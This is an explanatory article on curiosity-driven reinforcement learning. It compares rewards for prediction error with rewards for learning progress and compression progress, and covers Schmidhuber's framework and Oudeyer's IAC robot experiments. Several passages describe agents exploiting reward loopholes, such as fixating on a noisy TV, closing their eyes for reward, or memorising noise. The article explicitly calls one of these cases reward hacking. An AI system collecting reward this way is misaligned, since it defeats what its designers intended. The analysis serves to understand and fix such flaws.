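# Curiosity rewarded by learning progress and compression progress, and whether it exhausts itself

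## What is curiosity that is paid for progress?

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that lead a program to explore its surroundings in order to learn from them. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to repeat the kinds of action that brought high reward. The obvious reward in a video game is the score, while a robot that puts cups on a shelf might receive a point for each cup it places there unbroken.

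Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that engineers cannot write a detailed reward by hand for every environment. Where rewards are rare, an agent may take a very long time to find one. An *intrinsic reward* avoids these problems because the agent computes it from its own learning or experience, without needing to succeed at an outside task. The usual comparison is with infants. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, observes that even a baby with no pressing need moves its eyes, fingers and tongue and finds out what happens.

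Most curious agents contain a *world model*, a component that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action the agent is about to take. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara, 2026), an essay for general readers, gives the example of a cat who, before swiping at a mug on the edge of a table, already expects it to fall and make a noise. The *prediction error* is the difference between the model's prediction and what the agent then observes. After each observation, a learning algorithm corrects the model a little, so the error shrinks with practice on anything learnable. A separate component, the controller, chooses the actions. It receives the intrinsic reward and gets better at steering the agent towards whatever the designer has chosen to reward.

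The designer can reward the prediction error itself, so that a worse prediction brings a higher reward, or reward *learning progress*, the fall in the error over a recent period (or, in agents that practise skills, the rise in skill). A close relative is *compression progress*, the number of bits saved when an improved model re-encodes the same stored observations. Rewards for error and for progress send an agent to the same places for a while, but they diverge on anything the model cannot learn.

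### Reward for error, and the noisy TV

Rewarding an agent for prediction error is a sensible way to make it explore. The agent predicts badly where it has little experience, so the reward draws it there. As its model learns the place, the error and the reward both fall, and the agent goes elsewhere.

This works surprisingly well in many environments. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, without access to any score, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The better of the two versions they tested on all the Atari games scored higher than a random agent in 75% of them. In Breakout, for example, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks out more bricks. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learns to stay alive.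 OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that the curious agent outplayed agents trained on the score in a bowling game, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike.

Rewarding prediction error happened to encourage good bowling because the scoreboard flashed, but it isn't guaranteed to encourage useful behaviour. Suppose the agent is in a room with a television that shows static. Each frame is random, so the agent's model never learns to predict the next one. Its error doesn't fall, and the agent keeps earning reward for watching. *Noisy TV* is the standard name for a source of pure randomness that holds the attention of an agent rewarded for prediction error. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this behaviour as reward hacking, which means the agent collects the reward without doing what the designer intended.

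The television is the clearest case, but there are others. OpenAI lists three reasons why a prediction may be bad: the agent has seen nothing similar before, the outcome is random, or the model lacks the information or capacity to get it right. Only the first involves novelty, and the other two produce noisy TVs. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of moving leaves, which an agent that predicts raw pixels would find curious forever, although their motion makes no difference to it. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) imagine a robot that finds it rewarding to run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but it is effectively random to the robot, which would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. Schmidhuber brings up the digits of π, all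 of which a very short program can compute, although a simple statistical learner will predict them no better than true noise. Whether something is learnable therefore depends on the learner as well as on the world.

Burda and colleagues tested this trap by putting a television under the agent's control in a three-dimensional maze. Learning slowed drastically, though agents sometimes still reached the goal eventually. Bhaskara's claim that such an agent will stare at the screen forever describes the incentive fairly but overstates what happened in those runs.

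### Reward for progress: four displays

Suppose an agent watches four displays of black and white pixels, each for the same length of time. One is blank, one shows static, one shows a pattern that is easy to learn, and one shows a pattern that is hard to learn. At four points during the viewing, the designer measures the world model's error on each display, which is the share of pixels it predicts wrongly. Blind guessing would give an error of 0.5. The numbers are invented, and smoother than real ones would be.

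| Display | Error at the four checks | Progress between checks | Sum of errors | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Easy pattern | 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hard pattern | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

If the reward is the error, static ties with both patterns for the highest reward at the first check and with the hard pattern at the second. From the third check on, static gives a higher reward than anything else in the room, and that reward will still be 0.5 at the hundredth check.

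Rewarding progress changes the order of events. Between the first two checks, only the easy pattern yields a reward (0.3). In the next interval it still yields more than the hard one, 0.2 against 0.1. Then the easy pattern is mastered and yields nothing, while the reward for the hard pattern rises to 0.2. Static and the blank screen never yield a reward. The loss of reward once progress has stopped is called *boredom*, whether the pattern has been mastered or can't be learned. The term doesn't imply that the program feels anything. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, makes the same point with a dark room and a screen of white noise. One is perfectly predictable and the other perfectly unpredictable, and both are boring because neither lets the observer improve. He also applies the idea to music. A listener wants a song whose regularities are about to become clear, rather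 than one just played ten times in a row or one so unfamiliar that it sounds like noise.

In this example, the hard pattern and the static both stay at 0.5 from the first check to the second, so the progress reward is the same for both until the model starts to improve on the hard pattern. It did improve here because the agent watched all four displays equally. An agent that was free to choose might have stopped watching both for good after the first interval.

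In *Curiosity-Critic*, the technical paper behind Bhaskara's essay, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) object that the drop in error after a single learning step is a noisy signal, since it rests on one observation. Their own reward is the current error minus a running estimate of the error that would remain however long the model trained, which leaves the part that the model can still remove. They tested it in a 30-by-30 grid, where the left half is predictable and the right half is pure noise, and started the agent on the border. An agent rewarded for raw error entered the noisy half within a few thousand steps and never left. With the corrected reward, the agent spent about 70% of its late steps in the learnable half, and a version given the true noise level from the start spent about 95% there. Bhaskara calls the grid a toy, and although its two halves differ only in learnability, the agent that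 had to estimate the noise level still spent nearly a third of its late steps in the noisy half.

### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber proposed the first of these agents in 1990 and rewarded it for prediction error, assuming that the model would improve wherever its error was high. He later called that assumption optimistic. Within a year, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he noted that in a partly random world the old controller would concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, so he instead rewarded the change in the reliability of the model's predictions. He also wanted the system to learn easy things before hard ones, and saw that this too requires some estimate of what further learning would achieve. In a partly random world of 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. In the 2000s the idea moved into developmental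 robotics, which models robot learning on infant development. Oudeyer and colleagues criticized earlier work for asking only whether curiosity speeds up learning, mostly on abstract problems. They put a progress-driven robot on a baby's play mat to see whether its activities would grow more complex by themselves. Deep learning then brought back rewards for prediction error for a time. In 2017, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* named learning progress as one proposed remedy for the curiosity trap but set it aside on the ground that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it.

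### Three meanings of "self-extinguishing"

An agent rewarded for progress stops getting reward from anything it has mastered. Calling the whole drive "self-extinguishing" for this reason could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest is *local fading*, in which the reward from one domain falls to zero, as happens with the easy pattern after the third check. In his 2010 overview, Schmidhuber treats it as a fact that any learning algorithm for such agents has to cope with, since intrinsic rewards vanish wherever the predictor becomes perfect. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, find that the common remedies for the noisy TV rest on the same idea, that an object stops being interesting once there is nothing new to learn about it. Local fading concerns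 one object or domain at a time and does not specify what the agent does next.

A stronger claim is that the agent has a *bounded total reward*, meaning that the reward summed over its whole life cannot exceed some finite amount. The room with four displays has such a ceiling. The easy pattern gave rewards of 0.3 and then 0.2, or (0.5 − 0.2) + (0.2 − 0). The middle terms cancel, which leaves the first error minus the last. Bhaskara uses the same cancellation for sums of any length. An error that starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero can therefore yield at most 0.5 in reward, so the two patterns together can never yield more than 1.0, however long the agent watches. By the fourth check they have yielded 0.8. The ceiling would rise to 1.5 if someone added a fifth display with a new pattern and the model's error on it also started at 0.5. Whether a whole life has a ceiling depends on how much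 there is to learn in it and on how the designer measures progress.

*Coming to rest* means that the agent stops exploring. Neither fading rewards nor a ceiling on the total reward guarantees this. Schmidhuber's overview describes a world of red and blue boxes in which every red box holds a new and easily learnable pattern and every blue box holds noise. Each red box gives a reward once, and then that reward fades. The best policy is to open the next unopened red box, and an agent that follows it keeps going as long as there are red boxes left. The fading moves the agent on to the next box. With a ceiling on the total, the agent can also have reason to continue forever. Rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, yet none of them is zero, so the agent can always gain more. Even if the reward reached zero everywhere, that would not switch the agent off, because the controller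 would have no reason to prefer standing still to wandering about.

The inventors designed the drive to lose interest in each thing it masters so that it would look for another, and they never meant it to stop. Schmidhuber writes that the controller is "continually motivated to create more surprising data", and Herrmann and Schmidhuber hope for systems whose progress never ends.

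## How is compression progress computed?

In the room with four displays, progress was a drop in the share of pixels the model predicted wrongly. To measure compression progress, the agent counts bits instead. It needs a compressor, a program that looks for shorter ways to write down everything the agent has observed.

### Prediction as a way to save bits

A good predictor can be used to compress data. Suppose a program correctly predicts 990 out of 1,000 observations from the ones before them. Anyone who has the program can rebuild the whole record from just a list of the 10 mistakes, with the time of each and what happened instead. Schmidhuber makes this argument in *Driven by Compression Progress* and extends it to predictors that give probabilities, which allow short codes for likely events and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code for an event of probability p has −log₂ p bits,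 which is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits at 1/1,024. A predictor that learns to give higher probabilities to what actually happens therefore shortens the record. Conversely, choosing a short code for an outcome means treating it as likely.

The program itself takes up space, however. A *two-part code* consists of the bits that describe the model plus the bits that describe the data to someone who already has the model. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the model that makes this total smallest. In his 2010 overview, Schmidhuber gives the example of a 3-D simulation of the agent's surroundings. The first part of the code lists the polygons and surface textures, and the second lists every difference between the real and simulated observations. An extra polygon is worth adding only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

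If the designer left out the first part, the length of the program, the agent could earn a reward by memorising. A program that contains the whole record makes no errors on it, even if the record is random noise, so counting only errors would treat memorising as perfect learning. In a two-part code, memorising moves the bits from the data to the model without reducing the total.

The theoretical minimum is the record's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. No general method finds that program, so a working compressor gives only an upper bound on its length. Any regularity the compressor misses, such as the one hidden in well-encrypted data, counts as noise when the reward is computed.

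### Four steps and one subtraction

Schmidhuber's framework has four steps:

1. Store the entire raw history of actions, observations and rewards.
2. Spend some computing time on improving a compressor of that history.
3. Whenever the compressor improves, give the controller a reward in proportion to the bits saved.
4. Let a reinforcement learning algorithm choose actions that maximise the expected sum of these rewards.

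The first step, storing all sensory input, may be feasible. Schmidhuber estimates that half of the synapses in a human brain, at 6 bits each, could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second, a rate sufficient for a film of reasonable resolution. The framework lets the designer choose the compressor and the learning algorithm, and add an external reward to the intrinsic one.

With h for the stored history and C(p, h) for the number of bits that compressor p needs to encode it, the simplest form of the reward is

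reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Suppose an agent has stored 400 flashes of a lamp that repeats red, blue, red, green. The lamp could also flash yellow but never does, so a compressor with no model of the lamp needs 2 bits per flash to encode one of four possible colours. The model sizes in this example are invented. The descriptions don't include the number of flashes, because the agent already has it.

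| Model in use | Bits for the model | Bits for the 400 flashes | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four colours equally likely | 10 | 800 | 810 | none yet |
| Red half the time, blue and green a quarter each | 30 | 600 | 630 | 180 |
| Repeat red, blue, red, green | 50 | 0 | 50 | 580 |
| The same rule, after more study | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The compressor first learns how common the colours are. It can then write red with 1 bit and blue and green with 2 bits each, which averages 1.5 bits per flash. Finding the rule brings a much larger reward, because the rule reproduces all 400 flashes exactly. After that the reward stops. If the agent watches another 400 flashes, the rule already covers them, and the old and new compressors both need 50 bits. The agent could gain a little more by finding a shorter way to write the rule, but never more than 50 bits.

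The size of the reward depends on how much data the rule explains. With 16 stored flashes, the ignorant model needs only 42 bits, so adopting the 50-bit rule would make the record longer. With 4,000 flashes, the reward for the same discovery would be 7,960 bits instead of 760, so the amount of stored data affects any limit on the total reward.

### Why the history must stay fixed

The two compressors have to encode the same data. Suppose the record grows from 400 flashes to 800 while the compressor is learning how common the colours are. The old compressor needed 810 bits for the first 400 flashes, and the new one needs 30 + 1,200 = 1,230 bits for all 800. Comparing these totals gives 810 − 1,230 = −420 bits, a penalty for observing more, even though the compressor has improved. The old compressor would need 10 + 1,600 = 1,610 bits for the same 800 flashes, so the true saving is 1,610 − 1,230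 = 380 bits.

An agent with the mistaken reward would do best to observe things that add as few bits as possible, such as a dark room. Using averages instead of totals would create a different loophole. An agent that turned from static to a lamp that is always off would lower its average bits per observation and collect a reward without learning anything.

The order of the subtraction also matters. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, states the same-history rule but lists the new compressor before the old one in his first formula for the reward. With the simple subtraction he suggests, that order would make the reward negative for every improvement. A later formula in the same paper has the correct order, as does *Driven by Compression Progress*.

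The reward is a difference between two compressors, so it doesn't require a new observation. Schmidhuber describes two ways for an agent to have "fun", his word for this reward. The agent can find a better way to compress data it has already stored, or it can act to produce new data and then learn to compress that. An agent with a long, badly compressed history could therefore keep getting reward for a while without acting.

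### Late rewards and the cost of testing

Testing a compressor on the whole history takes time, and the agent has to keep acting while the test runs. Schmidhuber therefore runs two loops in parallel. In one, the controller chooses an action, observes the result, checks for a reward and learns from it. If no reward has arrived yet, the controller treats it as zero.

The compressor's loop is slower. It copies the history so far and measures how many bits the current compressor needs for that copy. A learning algorithm then trains a new compressor on the copy, perhaps partly during a "sleep" phase. The loop measures how many bits the new compressor needs for the same copy and sends the difference to the controller. Observations the agent makes after the copy don't enter the calculation until the next round.

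This arrangement can put a long delay between an action and its reward. Suppose the agent watches the lamp but has turned to a blank wall by the time the compressor finds the rule. The agent receives the 580-bit reward while facing the wall, and a simple learning algorithm would attribute the reward to looking there. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the delay may place a heavy burden on the controller. He suggests giving the controller extra inputs that mark events such as the start of an evaluation, so that it can learn which earlier actions led to the reward.

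A good controller also has to predict when the reward from each regularity will fade. Traditional reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do this optimally. Schmidhuber points to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal agent, as a solution in principle, but AIXI needs unlimited computing time.

Testing a compressor on the whole history also takes a lot of computation. If encoding one stored observation takes one unit of work, testing one compressor after every step of a life of T steps takes 1 + 2 + … + T units, or about T²/2. For a million steps, that is roughly 500 billion units. In his 2010 overview, Schmidhuber concedes that practical systems had so far looked only at parts of the history, and that each used an approximate measure of progress that took a constant amount of computation as the history grew.

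### Charging for running time

The shortest program for a history may be very slow. A variant of the measure therefore adds a charge for time:

C(p, h) = length of p in bits + log₂(time p takes to reproduce h).

Halving a program's running time counts as much as saving one bit, so a program that is 10 bits longer than another scores the same if it runs 1,024 times faster. Schmidhuber's summary page, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, similarly defines the reward as the bits and time needed to encode the data before learning minus those needed afterwards.

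The penalty for running time gives the agent a second way to make progress. Once it has the rule for the lamp, it can still get reward by finding a faster way to compute the colours. But the returns diminish quickly, because each further bit of reward requires doubling the speed again.

For agents that must predict in real time, Schmidhuber's overview limits the compressor's computing time instead of penalizing it. The compressor can run a fixed number of instructions per second, and the learning algorithm, which may be much slower, has to make it compress better within that limit.

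### What the early systems measured

Schmidhuber worked out this framework between 2006 and 2010, after he and his colleagues had built several curious agents. *Driven by Compression Progress* presents those agents as approximations of the framework. None of them carried out the subtraction on a full stored history.

The 1991 agents came closest to measuring learning progress directly. Schmidhuber gave the world model a companion network and described two versions. In the first, the companion learns to estimate how reliable the model is in each situation, for instance by estimating its expected error. The reward is the change in that estimate after a new observation. In the second, the companion learns to predict how much the next learning step will change the model's output, and the reward is the size of that predicted change. When the agent watches static, successive observations change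 the model's output in different directions. These changes cancel out over time, so a companion that learns slowly comes to predict almost no change.

The second version responds to any systematic change in the model's output, whether or not the change is an improvement. Oudeyer and colleagues worried about noise in single-step comparisons, as Bhaskara and Wang did later, and added that such comparisons fail for learners that memorise an experience at once. Schmidhuber replied that the 1991 system was designed to deal with chance fluctuations, and that the general theory avoids the problem by always testing on the entire history. The 1991 system never tested on the entire history, so his second point doesn't apply to it.

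The next design based its reward on changes in estimated probabilities. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) built an agent that counts what follows each action in each state and estimates probabilities from the counts. They tried three rewards. The first is the sum of the changes in the estimates. The second is the change in their entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The third is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new estimates and the old ones, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using the old probabilities if the new ones are correct.

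Their smaller test world had 10 states with 10 actions in each. In nine of the states every action had a fixed result, while in the tenth every action led to a random state, each with probability 1/10. The tenth state held nearly everything there was to learn, and the curious agents learned to go straight there. The agent had to learn the probabilities rather than predict the next outcome, so the state didn't act as a noisy TV. Each estimate changed less as the counts grew, so the reward shrank with practice.

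The agents took some time to find this out. After 1,024 steps, the summed divergence of their estimates from the true probabilities was 65 to 68, compared with about 3 for an agent acting at random. By 16,384 steps their estimates were more accurate than the random agent's, and after 262,144 steps the divergence was 0.35 for the curious agents and 1.07 for the random one. In a world of 100 states, the curious agent took 26 million steps to come close to a full model, while random exploration took 1.6 billion.

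Schmidhuber later described the 1995 reward as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that was only one of the three rewards, and the published results come from the other two. Storck and colleagues did, however, expect the choice of reward to make little difference.

An agent that only counts outcomes will never discover a rule like the one behind the digits of π. In 1997, Schmidhuber replaced the counters with two opposing modules that write programs in a general-purpose language. One module proposes a program to run as an experiment and bets on its outcome. The other can decline the bet, or accept it by making a contrary prediction. If it accepts, the system runs the program and transfers reward from the loser to the winner. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives the example of a bet, with a reward of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, on whether storage cell 15 will contain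 the number 5 after a certain program has run until it triggers an interrupt.

The reward here measures surprise relative to what the opponent has already learned, and the two modules' rewards always add up to zero. A module can earn reward from a regularity until its opponent learns it and stops taking the bet. Experiments also take time, which lowers the reward per unit of time and favors experiments where progress comes easily. The game avoids repeated tests on an ever longer history, but its rewards don't measure how many bits are saved.

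In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber still left it to future work to determine when an agent can measure progress accurately and efficiently without frequent tests on the whole history. The exact formula is best read as a standard for judging approximations.

### Three measures of progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare learning progress, information gain and compression progress. All three measure a change in the learner's uncertainty or in the length of its descriptions. They overlap a good deal, but none includes the others.

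*Learning progress* is the most flexible of the three because it works with any objective the designer chooses. But it doesn't account for the size of the model, so a learner can make progress on a record it has already seen by memorising the static in it.

*Information gain* is how far an observation shifts the agent's probabilities over possible worlds. It requires an agent that holds such probabilities, and it doesn't usually count the size of the model. For example, an agent that rolls a loaded die until it can estimate the odds to one more decimal place has gained information. But a two-part code has to store the extra digit, which may take more bits than it saves if the record of rolls is short.

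*Compression progress* counts the length of both parts of the code, the description of the model and the data encoded with it. For models trained on the negative log-likelihood, the usual objective for language models, the gap between learning progress and compression progress is small because that objective is the length of the data under the ideal code. The remaining gap comes from the length of the model's description.

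Information gain and compression progress can also be closely related mathematically. *VIME* (2016), which rewards an agent for information gain about the weights of a neural network, derives a formula for compression progress from a standard description length for such networks. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new beliefs to the old ones, and compression progress is the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. The two generally have different values, but the choice between them made no significant difference to the agents in *VIME*'s experiments.

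Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main criticism, which applies to all three measures, is that each can be computed only after the learner has trained, but an agent has to decide beforehand what is worth studying. The agent could learn to predict its own progress, as the companion networks of 1991 did. But the correct prediction changes as the agent learns, measuring each true value may take a full round of training, and when the model improves, it is hard to tell which of many observations were responsible.

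## How does intelligent adaptive curiosity choose what to do next?

Intelligent adaptive curiosity (IAC) is a method that Oudeyer and colleagues developed for robots in the mid-2000s. It uses the progress a robot made most recently in each kind of activity as the estimate of the progress it will make there next. To do this, the robot must sort its experience into kinds of activity and keep a running record of how well it predicts each kind.

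### From memory to regions

Each experience consists of a situation and an outcome. The situation is the list of sensor readings and motor settings at the moment the robot acts, and the outcome is the list of sensor readings one step later. The robot stores these as numbers, with no information about what each one represents, such as the speed of a wheel or the pitch of a sound.

All experiences start in a single *region*. When a region has collected 250 of them, the algorithm splits it in two along one of the numbers, for example by putting every situation with a pitch below 0.5 in one half and the rest in the other. It picks the number and the cutting point that make the outcomes within each half as similar as possible, as measured by their variance, weighted by how many experiences each half holds. The halves fill up and split in turn, so the regions become finer wherever the robot spends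 its time.

Every region has its own predictor, which Oudeyer and colleagues call an expert. An expert learns only from the experiences in its region, so practice at biting can't overwrite what the robot has learned about looking. In their experiments, an expert found the stored situation most like the present one and predicted the same outcome. They estimate that with this method, a robot acting about once a second could keep 34 days of experience, or 3 million items, in 230 megabytes and still make a prediction within a few milliseconds.

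### The error curve and the choice

Before each action, the expert for the relevant region predicts the outcome. The robot then acts, measures the squared error and adds it to that region's list. Since the prediction comes before the outcome, an expert can't lower its error by memorising random noise. The list contains only errors from visits to that region, so two consecutive entries may be many actions apart.

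Single errors jump around, so the algorithm averages them. If e(t) is the latest error in a region's list, the mean error is

m(t) = [e(t) + e(t−1) + … + e(t−θ)] / (θ + 1),

and learning progress is the earlier mean minus the present one:

L(t) = m(t−τ) − m(t).

Oudeyer and colleagues typically set θ to 25 and τ to 15. Each mean then covers 26 errors, and the two windows share 11 of them. The shared errors cancel, so progress equals the sum of the oldest 15 of the last 41 errors minus the sum of the newest 15, all divided by 26. Progress is positive when the error falls and negative when it rises.

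Here is one choice between two regions, with invented errors.

| Region | Average of the oldest 15 errors | Average of the newest 15 errors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking around | 0.40 | 0.14 | 15 × 0.26 / 26 = 0.15 |
| Biting | 0.83 | 0.70 | 15 × 0.13 / 26 = 0.075 |

The robot lists the actions it could take now, or a random sample of them if there are infinitely many. It finds the region each action would fall into and takes that region's latest progress as the expected reward. Every looking action scores 0.15 and every biting action 0.075, so the robot looks around. A robot rewarded for raw error would bite instead, because the error is 0.70 for biting and 0.14 for looking. Later, when the error for looking has levelled off and its progress is zero, the robot bites, because biting still scores 0.075.

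The robot ignores the scores and acts at random in a fixed share of cases. The description of the algorithm gives this share as 35%, although the results of the first experiment refer to 15%. A region's score changes only when the robot visits it, so without random actions, a temporarily low score could make the robot permanently abandon a learnable activity.

The robot also looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan its way through a dull stretch to reach something learnable. Oudeyer and colleagues note that any standard reinforcement learning method could maximise the sum of future rewards instead, but they used only the immediate reward to make the results easier to interpret.

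### Why progress must stay within a region

An earlier design compared the robot's current prediction error with its error shortly before, even if it had been doing something else then. The robot could therefore earn reward just by switching to something easier to predict, the same loophole as in rewarding a drop in the average bits per observation. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, give the example of a mobile robot that bumps into walls at random, which it predicts badly, and then stops to look at a wall, which it predicts well. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, describe the same trap with a noisy TV, where the robot stands in front of the static and keeps opening and closing its eyes.

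Suppose the error is 0.5 with the eyes open and 0 with them closed. Closing them earns the robot a reward of 0.5. Opening them raises the error by the same amount, so the total reward over a full cycle is zero if the robot counts that rise as a negative reward. But a robot that looks only one step ahead will still close its eyes for 0.5 rather than practise something that lowers its error by 0.02. A random action will eventually open them again, and the robot can then close them for the same reward.

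With separate regions, the robot compares its error with its eyes closed to its error the last few times they were closed, and both are 0. With its eyes open, both are 0.5. The error hasn't fallen in either case, so the robot gets no reward.

This protection depends on how well the regions separate the activities. When a region splits, each half gets a copy of the parent's list of errors. An easy half therefore starts with many errors from the hard half, and its average error will fall over the next 40 or so visits even if its expert learns nothing. Comparing progress between regions also requires errors in comparable units. Oudeyer and colleagues leave open how to do this for activities that use different kinds of representation.

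### A toy that responds to sounds

The first test was a simulation of a two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicted its distance from the toy one step later. The toy responded to the pitch:

- Low sounds (up to 0.33) made it move at random, so the distance was unpredictable.
- Middle sounds made it stop, so the distance depended on the robot's own wheels. This was learnable but took practice.
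- High sounds (from 0.67) made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero.

Oudeyer and colleagues followed the robot's behaviour for 5,000 actions. For the first 250, it had only one region, so every action had the same score and it made all the sounds equally often. The first split separated the high sounds from the rest. The error for the high sounds then fell sharply, and the robot mostly made those sounds. Some of this early fall may come from the inherited errors rather than from learning.

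Meanwhile, random actions kept adding experiences to the other region, which split into middle and low sounds after about 320 actions. Once the error for the high sounds had levelled off near zero and the error for the middle sounds had begun to fall, the robot switched to the middle sounds and started to vary its wheel speeds. The error for the low sounds rose to a plateau and stayed there, and the robot rarely made those sounds.

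Oudeyer and Kaplan had already run a similar simulation with other settings. They averaged 150 errors instead of 26, compared means 150 errors apart, and let the robot act at random 10% of the time. That robot also took up the high sounds first and then the middle ones, so the order doesn't seem to depend on one particular choice of values.

Oudeyer and colleagues also measured how quickly the robot learned to predict the effects of the middle sounds, using separate test cases. At first, a robot that acted at random was ahead, because a third of its actions fell in the middle zone while the curious robot focused on the high sounds. In a typical run, the curious robot switched after about 3,000 actions and then spent 85% of its time on the middle sounds. Over 100 simulations, its error levelled off after about 4,600 actions on average, compared with about 12,000 for the random robot. The curious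 robot's main advantage was speed, since the final errors were close, at 0.09 and 0.096 in the typical run.

### A robot dog on a play mat

For the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, a four-legged robot made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. Five numbers set the details of these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

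Each action took about a second, and a single experiment lasted nearly a day. The robot waited for the toys to come to rest before each new action, so the outcome didn't depend on what it had done to them before. This made the effects easier to learn. Random actions would rarely have produced a bite or a swing, because the robot had to aim the right movement at the right toy. It also had to look towards a swinging toy to notice it.

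The experimenters tracked how often the robot used each movement, where it was looking, and how often it managed to bite or bash a toy. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot concentrated on one activity after another:

1. a random mix of all the movements
2. looking around, without biting or bashing
3. biting in all directions
4. bashing in all directions
5. looking again, but only around one of the toys
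6. biting the toy that can be bitten, in two separate bouts
7. bashing the toy that can be bashed.

The 2004 paper reports a similar run with a robot that split its regions after only 50 experiences and acted at random 20% of the time. During some periods in the run's last phase, the robot aimed the right movement at the right toy 30 times as often as it would have by chance.

To get more than a handful of runs, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand actions of the real robot, trained a simulator on them, and ran the curious robot in it 200 times. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of repeated successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of the runs it followed a full sequence, in which looking came first and undirected attempts came before well-aimed ones for both biting and bashing. In one of the other runs, the robot concentrated on bashing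 before biting, and in another it concentrated on well-aimed bashing first.

Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34% high because so many other sequences were possible. Whether it is high is hard to judge without knowing how often a robot with a different drive would have produced the same sequence. Some of the order probably also comes from the way regions split. They only get finer, so the robot may well have a region for biting in general before it has one for biting towards the toy.

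A later version of the experiment included an adult robot that imitated the learner's sounds when the learner looked at it while vocalising. Oudeyer's web page *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development* describes the most common sequence. After a period of mismatched attempts, such as making sounds at a toy elephant, the learner first learned to bite the elephant, then to bash a hanging toy, and finally to make sounds at the adult. Some runs with the same robot and mat turned out very differently.

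### When an activity runs out

Oudeyer and colleagues call a situation that currently offers the most progress a *progress niche*. A niche depends on the robot's body and past learning as well as the environment, and it disappears as the robot learns to predict it. The strongest evidence for this local fading comes from the simulation with the toy, where the experimenters plotted the error in each region. The error for the high sounds flattened near zero, and the robot moved on.

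The evidence from the play mat is less direct, because the published curves show what the robot did rather than how much reward it received. A robot that always picks the highest score will also leave an activity that still offers some progress if another offers more. The robot returned to both looking and biting after dropping them, though it returned to a narrower version of looking, focused on one toy. So the reward fades for a region as the algorithm has drawn it, and what an observer would call one activity may contain several regions.

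Neither experiment shows what the robot does when nothing is left to learn. The toy robot's learning about the middle sounds, the last learnable part, levelled off after about 4,600 actions on average, and the published record of its behaviour stops at 5,000. The detailed description of the play mat run ends with the robot bashing the right toy.

The algorithm has no stopping rule, so it would keep choosing actions. Oudeyer and colleagues compare the drive to hunger, but unlike hunger, which eating can satisfy, this drive is supposed to keep learning progress as high as possible. If every error curve were flat, the scores would reflect only chance fluctuations, which are largest where the errors are noisiest. With the published settings, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 would produce false progress with a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.002 in a mastered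 region where the errors vary by only 0.01. The noisy region would then often have the highest score, so a robot that had mastered everything else might return to it, though only a much longer run could show whether this happens.

### Better regions, and then goals

Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, point out that the original algorithm was never optimised for efficient learning. Their version, Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, measures progress slightly more simply. It takes the most recent errors in a region, subtracts the sum of the newer half from the sum of the older half, and divides by the total number of errors. They also made four larger changes.

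The most important change for comparing progress is in where R-IAC cuts a region. IAC cuts a region to separate different outcomes, but the robot may have mastered both sides equally well, and then the cut doesn't help it choose what to do next. R-IAC tries several evenly spaced cuts along each dimension and keeps the one with the largest difference in progress between the two sides. This separates places where the robot is learning quickly from places where it has stalled.

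R-IAC also keeps the parent region after a split, so it continues to measure progress in the parent as well as the children and can choose any of them. IAC deletes the parent, so it can measure progress only on a smaller and smaller scale.

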